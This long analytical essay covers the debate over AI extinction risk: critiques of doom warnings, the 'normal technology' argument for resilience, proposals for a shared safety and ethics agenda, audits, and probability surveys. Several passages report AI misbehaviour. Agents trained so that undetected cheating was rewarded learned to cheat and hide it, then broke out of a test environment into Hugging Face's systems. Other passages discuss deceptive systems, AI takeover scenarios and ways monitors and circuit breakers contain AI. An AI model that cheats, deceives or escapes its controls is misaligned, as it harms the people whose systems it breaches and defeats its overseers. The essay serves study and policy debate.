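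Some companies also have an interest in playing down the risk of extinction. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed the extinction statement, which is surprising if such warnings are good for business. While working for Google, Agüera y Arcas wrote an essay against making extinction a global priority, in which he warned that fear of rogue AI could lead governments to control advanced research as tightly as nuclear weapons research. A company might dislike such controls much more than a rule about biased software.

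Warnings about AI are harder to explain as sales talk when they come from people who have left AI companies. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. When Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". The warnings also predate both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, Ball says the industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, but he traces such warnings back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out the year before OpenAI was founded.

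Whittaker was unimpressed by Hinton's departure. She told Fast Company that she had not seen him support the Google employees who took real risks to oppose harmful projects years earlier. That may be a fair criticism of his record, but it does not show that his warning serves Google.

Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and Richards and colleagues say the same of most people who raise the alarm. But they argue that a sincere warning can still help a company. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who says that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for real dangers "whether intentionally or not". The resignations don't refute this version of the argument, since a former employee can keep describing AI in the terms he learned at work.

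In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public event, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace those terms to a set of ideologies. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics object to the central role these movements give AGI in human history, and some say that concern about existential risk is rooted in eugenics. If Gebru and Torres are right about the influence of these ideas, someone could believe in both the promise and the danger of AGI without any financial motive.

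Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. Defenders reply that the label lumps distinct ideas together and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who argue for prevention believe. An idea's history can be a good reason to examine its assumptions, but it cannot show whether a future AI system would be controllable.

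The Hugging Face incident is Ball's best example of how such language can help a company. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, gave a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account the company was negligent, and describing the model as rogue obscures that.

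A safety researcher could fully accept Mitchell's explanation and still find the incident alarming, because it shows that a leading company failed to monitor a model capable of breaking into someone else's systems. Both sides then have a reason to hold OpenAI responsible. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* similarly uses the companies' own warnings to argue against them. It asks why society gives private firms such power over the future when AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is one of them.

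## The case against basing policy on extinction forecasts

Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity run from almost nothing to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who calls any such figure a wild guess and thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also cites the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance at 99.99 per cent. Depending on which of them it believed, a parliament might barely plan for extinction or ban the technology.

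Some people conclude that lawmakers should not base policy on these forecasts, but they disagree about what to do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend more on defences that would be useful however AI turns out. Many investors and executives want governments to let AI grow with as few restrictions as possible.

### Slow change and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep control of, and expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive. They still think those effects could be large. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and have since compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial revolution.

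Their timescale depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but someone must then turn it into a product, and organisations must change how they work. Electric motors made little visible difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories benefited only once their owners rebuilt them around production lines and trained workers differently.

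Adoption should be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already found. Narayanan and Kapoor use the failure to explain why fields where mistakes are dangerous are slow to adopt complex models. But hospitals were using the tool before anyone caught the mistake, which is also a reason not to rely on that caution.

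The economy has so far behaved roughly as one would expect if AI is adopted slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) notes that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with its position on safety, accepts that average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent in the United States fit this account. But the paper also concedes that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's network without first retraining a workforce.

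Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. AI safety researchers often assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining dangerous power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

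Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will test systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. A robot that robbed a shop when sent to buy paperclips would be withdrawn for repair long before anyone let it run a factory. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems but much less persuasive for the deceptive systems Häggström fears, whose success at small tasks would reveal little about how they would handle large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help catch it.

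Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might settle whether it is. Astronomers faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider existing probability estimates for AI too poorly grounded to guide policy, so they want governments to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years and knew what to measure, whereas nobody knows whether research on AI will produce an answer before somebody builds a dangerous system.

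### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to absorb a failure or attack and recover, whatever caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with "nonproliferation", which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI. A government pursuing nonproliferation might require licences, restrict exports of advanced chips, or ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

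They doubt that such limits can last. Countries trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can at least watch for enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore delay the spread of a model only briefly. They agree that the delay could help defenders, but a government that relied on it would be very vulnerable once a model leaked. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies supplying everyone else, so one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as computer worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

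Building models that refuse harmful requests has a different weakness. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and staff training work against the fraudster even if the model writes the email. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar defences against other threats: searching for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report such flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

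They also object to restrictions on political grounds, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An intervention is "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, to the extent that it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Mandatory DNA screening also partly meets this description, since it burdens honest laboratories before any attack, but the burden is light and laboratories can still buy what they need.

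Suppose a third applicant asked Ana and Ben's foundation for a million dollars to keep hospitals running during cyberattacks. Ana and Ben could both see the project's value without agreeing about extinction, because it would help whether the attacker was a teenager, a hostile state or a rogue AI system. But they could still disagree about whether it was the best use of the money, since Ana would prefer the deception test unless she expected the new project to save more than 400 lives. Narayanan and Kapoor would say Ana has no sound basis for the estimate behind that figure.

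### Sincere warnings and neglected defences

In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, on whether the AI safety movement should be a "big tent" or a "small tent". They complained that commentators were treating warnings of extinction as either true or dishonest, when the warnings could also be sincere, wrong and bad for safety. They reject both the forecast and the claim, common among critics of AI companies, that executives spread it for profit.

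In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety community that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophe. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Covid arrived within months, and even afterwards governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations made by at least eleven high-level panels since the 2009 flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster rather than for preparation.

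Some invented figures illustrate how good a bargain this could be. At $1 to $2 per person, the whole world would pay roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year. If a pandemic of that size came once a century and preparation prevented a tenth of the deaths, that would save 50,000 to 80,000 lives a year on average, at no more than $320,000 each. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to this kind of arithmetic for pandemics, and they credit effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, with championing the cause. They object to extending the arithmetic to longtermism and extinction from AI. The distinction has a reasonable basis, since past pandemics give some idea of how often to expect another.

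They are even more worried about cybersecurity, where they say hardly anyone studies how failures could cascade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet. They find his wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study. Narayanan is less gloomy in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, where he says of preparedness for catastrophe, "We have work to do but we're on track."

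The pandemic example also points to a problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal, because governments that will not spend $2 a person on a familiar danger may not pay for resilience against AI either. They acknowledged in May that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government is not known for doing well. Restricting a handful of companies is politically easier. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be the right advice, but a safety researcher who expects dangerous systems within five years will wonder whether there is time to follow it.

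### Lessons from environmental alarm

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, reaches a similar conclusion from experience with other risks. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating what they consider the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from the environmental movement's predictions of doom. They have learned to check each step leading to a predicted catastrophe, and they say new risks usually resemble old ones much more than people admit.

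The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* supplies some of the evidence for this outlook. The world has warmed by almost 1.5 degrees in about a century, yet deaths per person from extreme weather and climate have fallen by at least 96 percent. The Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* quotes the critic Frank Kermode's remark that "Apocalypse can be disconfirmed without being discredited," meaning that people can go on believing in an apocalypse after predictions of it fail.

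This history is a good reason to ask for a detailed causal story, but it is weak evidence that AI cannot cause extinction. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past prediction was bound to look wrong. Some predictions of disaster also fail because people act on them, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. And if deaths from storms fell because people became richer and better protected, that supports building defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

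The Breakthrough essay is more convincing when it examines particular scenarios. In 2025, the research organisation RAND tried to rule out ways AI might cause extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay asks why a system able to take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. It adds that a nuclear war killing hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived, and concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety.

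They apply the same scrutiny to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents had learned to cheat and hide it. The company then gave them impossible tasks and vast amounts of computing power. On this account, the agents didn't need a will of their own to break in. But safety researchers' concern doesn't depend on the agents having one either, because a system that has learned to deceive people because deception was rewarded can be dangerous without wanting anything.

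People use "misalignment" loosely, applying it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. But calling the concept "incoherent" for that reason goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by treating the first case as misuse and reserving "misalignment" for the second.

### Growth first

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes two overlapping groups that want AI to advance faster. Effective accelerationists expect it to improve medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work. The "tech right" shares their optimism but adds the nationalist argument that regulation would help China overtake the United States. The investor Marc Andreessen made an early case for acceleration in his 2023 blog post *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that fears of extinction were overblown and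 that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed. In 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, became one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown. Most AI companies use Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could lose customers if AI development slowed.

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means people will die who could have been saved. Suppose AI research would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, and a six-month pause delayed the treatment by six months. Another 50,000 people would die. But the pause could still be expected to save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive today by more than one in 160,000. Anyone who rejects the pause because of the delayed treatment must therefore believe that it would reduce the risk by less than that, so the growth-first case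 depends on forecasts about both extinction and cures.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account weakens this argument as well as the case for alarm. If hospitals take decades to make full use of new technology, a six-month gap between models might delay treatment by much less, because doctors would still be learning to use earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so they worry less about how quickly laboratories improve it.

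Supporters of growth also argue that rules entrench large firms. A licence that costs $5 million a year to obtain and keep would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but unaffordable for a start-up with a budget of $3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that licensing would concentrate the market. Yet Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, joined Andreessen and the investor Ben Horowitz in founding Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour AI regulation. Because OpenAI is one of the biggest AI companies, his opposition is some evidence that regulation does not mainly protect such companies, though he may expect other kinds of rules.

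### Where the two views part

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI's risks, strengthen the safety net for workers who lose their jobs, and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Someone who puts growth first could accept public money for hospital security, because it doesn't slow AI companies down, but would find the tax much harder to accept.

The dispute over liability is partly about how far to trust existing law. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with AI's dangers. He cites Donald Trump, who promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and to rely on the criminal and civil courts, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Khan wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products.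 But she also said that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside this, so she was arguing for enforcement rather than against new law. Vigorous prosecution under existing law could slow a company down more than a new reporting rule would.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider liability useful but incomplete, because victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm and fear of lawsuits can deter useful work. They argue that mines, meatpackers and airlines once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise partly because a regulator took away Cruise's licence. A comparison of a few companies cannot prove that safety is profitable.

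The sharpest disagreement is over mandatory defences. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, while the tech right thinks AI research and deployment should be free of regulation. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that lawmakers can act on such problems without an extinction forecast because they can target failures that anyone can observe. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, for example, did not require the city to take a view on superintelligence.

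### An adversary society cannot recover from

AI safety researchers reply that relying on resilience assumes society can recover from an adversary's attack. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a ransomware attack because its staff are still alive and the criminals overlooked the backup. A system that planned better than every defender might not overlook anything. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, so one will eventually exceed human intelligence. Many forecasters add that AI will soon start improving itself, which would make today's judgements about its limits useless.

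Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A drug trial still takes time however clever the system becomes, and a bank can still require a person to approve a payment. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings power, but such limits work only while people maintain them. OpenAI's test environment was also an outside limit, and the agents got through it because the company had secured it badly.

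Even a pessimist has reason to want better defences. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that a hostile system attacks multiplied by the chance that society fails to stop it. Suppose Ana's 5 per cent estimate assumes that any attack would succeed. Defences that cut an attack's chance of success from 100 to 99 per cent would then save four million lives in expectation. The safety reply defeats the case for resilience only if defences would make practically no difference. But the reply is right that the ability to recover is not enough, because defences against extinction have to work the first time.

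Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme should therefore appeal to both sides. They describe early-warning systems, incident reports and more expertise in government as policies that would help whatever happens. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that their policy conclusions are probably right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, Western countries cannot safely slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

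Open-weight models are the main point of conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote competition, partly through open releases, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is harder after an open release, because a government that has misjudged the danger cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a subsidy or merge its regulators.

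## The case for a shared agenda

People who disagree about extinction risk can agree on more than early-warning systems and incident reports. Some researchers think the AI safety and AI ethics communities should work together on whatever both already want, without waiting to settle that disagreement. They argue that the two communities share many practical aims, and that present harms may make an existential catastrophe more likely.

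### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law. People reach one when they support the same measure for different reasons and leave the argument about reasons unsettled. Stix and Maas say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They recommend this kind of agreement when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. They think AI policy meets both conditions, but acknowledge that others may not find it so urgent.

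Stix and Maas give the example of technology that watches and manipulates people. Someone in AI ethics may want to restrict it because companies and governments already use it to steer what people do. Someone in AI safety may fear that a future government could use a more powerful version to impose its values on every later generation. Both can support the same restriction. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for agreement on military AI, disinformation, and the publication of research that criminals could misuse.

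Stix and Maas also think that experts who quarrel in public lose influence, because officials start treating them as rival lobbies. In 2003, a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to engage politicians as a result. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and won over officials, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. The missile campaign suggests that a coalition needs a specific demand, though three or four chosen cases cannot show that unity usually works.

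### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Stix and Maas mostly treat present harms and existential risk as separate concerns that happen to call for some of the same policies. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can cause an existential catastrophe. The usual picture, which she calls "decisive" existential risk, is of a sudden, large-scale catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In "accumulative" existential risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

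Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war. No single AI system in the scenario sets out to destroy humanity or has the power to do so.

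The hardest step to accept is that the collapse would be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid also showed that a connected world can recover from a global shock. She acknowledges that her hypothesis still needs testing, for instance with computer simulations of how such failures interact.

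*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the idea to argue that safety researchers should study declining shared prosperity and impaired learning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to everyday conversations with AI, though it offers its scenario as an illustration rather than evidence. People who worry about extinction have written about slow decline before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that Bostrom wrote in 2002 about a future in which evolutionary pressures wear away humanity's core values. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who expects progress to stall therefore has less reason to fear them.

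Even if Kasirzadeh is right, some present harms may not affect humanity's survival, and she doesn't claim otherwise. Ana expects the deception test to save 380 more lives than the hospital audit. For her to vote for the audit on these grounds, it would have to make up that difference by cutting the chance of extinction by about one in 21 million. Nobody knows whether auditing one hospital program could do that. The argument is more plausible for measures that protect whole systems, such as power grids or elections. It may also be the wrong argument for people who care most about justice, since what the Detroit police owed Robert Williams had nothing to do with humanity's survival.

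Kasirzadeh also proposes different institutions for the two kinds of risk. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. A government could build both, but it would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

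### How much the research overlaps

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities handle their differences. In "radical confrontation", they try to discredit each other. In "disengagement", they avoid the argument, often in the name of neutrality. In "compartmentalised coexistence", they attend the same conferences but hold separate sessions, so that each can mention the other's concerns without changing its own work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which people say plainly where they disagree and look for problems they can solve together.

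To find problems that AI ethics and AI safety share, one author labelled all 3,550 papers in the collection by reading their titles and abstracts in random order. Each paper received up to three risk categories from its own field's list, which had 60 entries for ethics and 56 for safety. The author also labelled each paper from the combined list, and treated an ethics paper that fitted a safety category, or the reverse, as a sign of overlap.

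Besides transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, both fields studied malicious use and systems that fail when conditions change. Environmental inequity, software that manages workers, and people's inability to contest automated decisions appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers. The safety papers were almost alone in covering tampering with the reward signals that guide AI agents, AI that repeatedly improves itself, and collusion between AI agents.

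Ethics and safety researchers who work on the same problem may want different solutions. Ethics researchers want AI systems to explain their decisions so that someone can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers hope to use explanations to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do.

Safety and ethics papers have grown more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making everyone sound alike. They also deliberately set aside goals that might be irreconcilable, so their map is better evidence that the two fields share subjects than that their aims are compatible.

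AI safety and AI ethics researchers study some of the same subjects but do not often write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the authors by the keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category, a measure known as homophily.

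They also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of up to five co-authorships. For pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, the share was 16.9 per cent, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random. For pairs of ethics authors, it was only 15 per cent. Ethics researchers are therefore poorly connected to one another as well as to safety researchers.

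The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the groups depends on a handful of brokers. Yet when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the same people still lay on 52.9 per cent of the routes. The divide itself therefore accounts for only a little of this concentration. Most of it arises because a few prolific authors connect everybody in the network.

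The 83.1 per cent figure also overstates how cleanly researchers divide, since 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. That share is itself hard to interpret, because a paper on a single narrow subject counted as mixed if it used both "explainability", which was on the safety list, and "transparency", which was on the ethics list.

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual. The overlap in subjects fits that view, but co-authorship cannot show whether people avoid each other because of the quarrel or because they trained in different departments. Roytburg and Miller presented the work at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the fields together. They noted that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

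### An audit that both sides want

Independent audits, in which outsiders examine an AI system, are a good test of a shared agenda because safety and ethics researchers already use similar methods. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers rely on "red-teaming", or attacking a model to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers rely on "sociotechnical" audits, which look for bias in a system and in the people and institutions around it.

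Both kinds of auditor need protection from retaliation and access that a company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results. Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter calling for a "safe harbour" for independent AI evaluation as an example of people from different camps working together.

The designs differ once someone has to write the tests. Suppose a company sells hospitals a language model that answers medical questions and recommends patients for extra care. A fairness auditor runs it on the records of 10,000 patients who need that care, 5,000 from each of two ethnic groups. The model fails to recommend 200 patients in one group and 400 in the other. The auditor reports a serious failure, because one group is twice as likely to go without the extra care.

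A safety auditor makes 10,000 attempts to trick the same model into explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen, and succeeds once. A fairness auditor could reasonably ignore an error that rare, but the safety auditor may want to stop the release, because a terrorist needs only one method that works and can reuse it. Neither auditor's tests would have found the problem the other auditor found.

The auditors would also disagree about timing and publication. The safety auditor wants to finish before anyone can use the model. The fairness auditor needs to see it in a working hospital, where doctors may correct its mistakes or trust it too much. Patients need the fairness results to challenge decisions, but publishing the successful trick would help attackers. A rule that auditors must publish everything would suit the fairness audit but make the safety audit dangerous. A sensible compromise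 would be to publish the safety auditor's conclusion but withhold the method, though outsiders would have to take more on trust.

Roytburg and Miller propose joint benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attacks and to treat groups fairly. If a benchmark instead averaged the two results, a company could offset its model's discrimination against patients by making the model more secure.

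### Where the agreement could fail

Shared vocabulary can hide a conflict. If a law required only "safety audits", each community could think it had won, until the regulator decided what "safety" meant. Bristow and colleagues point out that using the word only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it harms. Stix and Maas warn that agreeing on a vague principle would conceal the disagreement without producing a policy. They propose agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named tests. That would expose the conflict early, although some coalitions would then break up before achieving anything.

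Another worry is that the better-funded side will control the shared agenda. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics see the safety community as better organised and better at getting sympathisers into influential positions, while some on the safety side dispute that resources are unequal. If nearly all qualified auditors had trained in red-teaming, fairness tests might become a formality even under a law that gave both equal weight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people can cite the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. They also accept that confrontation may sometimes be more useful than a compromise that weakens regulation.

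Institutions can offer some protection. Roytburg and Miller suggest that reviewers from both fields should judge joint research, and Bristow and colleagues suggest assigning different concerns to different teams within a government. Separate teams help only if each has a secure budget, because otherwise the stronger team can absorb the weaker one. Some people in AI ethics also want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits AI companies, whether or not the risk is real, and safety researchers would lose little by doing so.

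Agreement is hardest to maintain when the parties have to rank what they have agreed on. Ana and Ben could both support independent audits of the hospital model. But if the auditor has 1,000 hours and each examination takes 600, they must decide which one to do properly, and their different estimates of extinction risk matter again. Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out their limits in advance. They call such agreements a stopgap, and warn that settling too soon on one policy could cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

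Their proposal is therefore much more useful for some measures than for others. It is no help in deciding how a foundation should divide a fixed budget, and little help when one side wants to release a model openly and the other wants to restrict access to it. A safe harbour avoids both problems, because protecting a red-teamer from a lawsuit takes nothing away from someone testing for bias.

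## Why probability estimates differ, and whether they can guide policy

When a foundation can fund only one of two good projects, its choice may depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 0.4 per cent or 10 per cent. Surveys of well-informed people have produced both figures. The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different people about different events, but people who have studied the same arguments also disagree.

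### What the surveys measured

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from May and June 2026 by the institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Panel members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, both if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

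In late 2022 the same institute ran a forecasting tournament on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, late 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, late 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
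| Researcher survey, December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The two medians of 10 per cent are estimates of different outcomes. The institute would count a disaster that killed a billion people, but AI Impacts would count it only if it also left humanity permanently powerless. Only AI Impacts would count a takeover by AI systems that kept everyone alive. The institute's figure also assumes rapid progress, and its median for slow progress is 2 per cent. Someone who accepts both of the institute's medians, and gives rapid progress a one in four chance and slow progress three in four, should put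 the risk at 4 per cent (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2).

The figure in a headline also depends on whether the writer uses the mean or the median. The mean answer in the AI Impacts survey was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That is almost twice the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1 and 25 per cent. If three experts answer 0.1, 1 and 50 per cent, their mean is 17 per cent, although two of them think the danger is at most 1 per cent.

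About nine in ten of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply. If three in five of them would have answered below 5 per cent, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 per cent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous round. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear extinction. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigns different versions of the extinction question at random, and all three versions had a median of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. So the exact wording made little difference to the people who replied, but nobody knows what the others would have said. They might even be more worried, since AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading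 AI companies, which now publish less.

Estimates from volunteers and insiders can be far higher. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent beforehand. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the views of several AI company researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming governments impose no regulation and companies do not agree to slow down. People call all of these numbers "p(doom)", but comparing them without their dates and conditions is almost meaningless.

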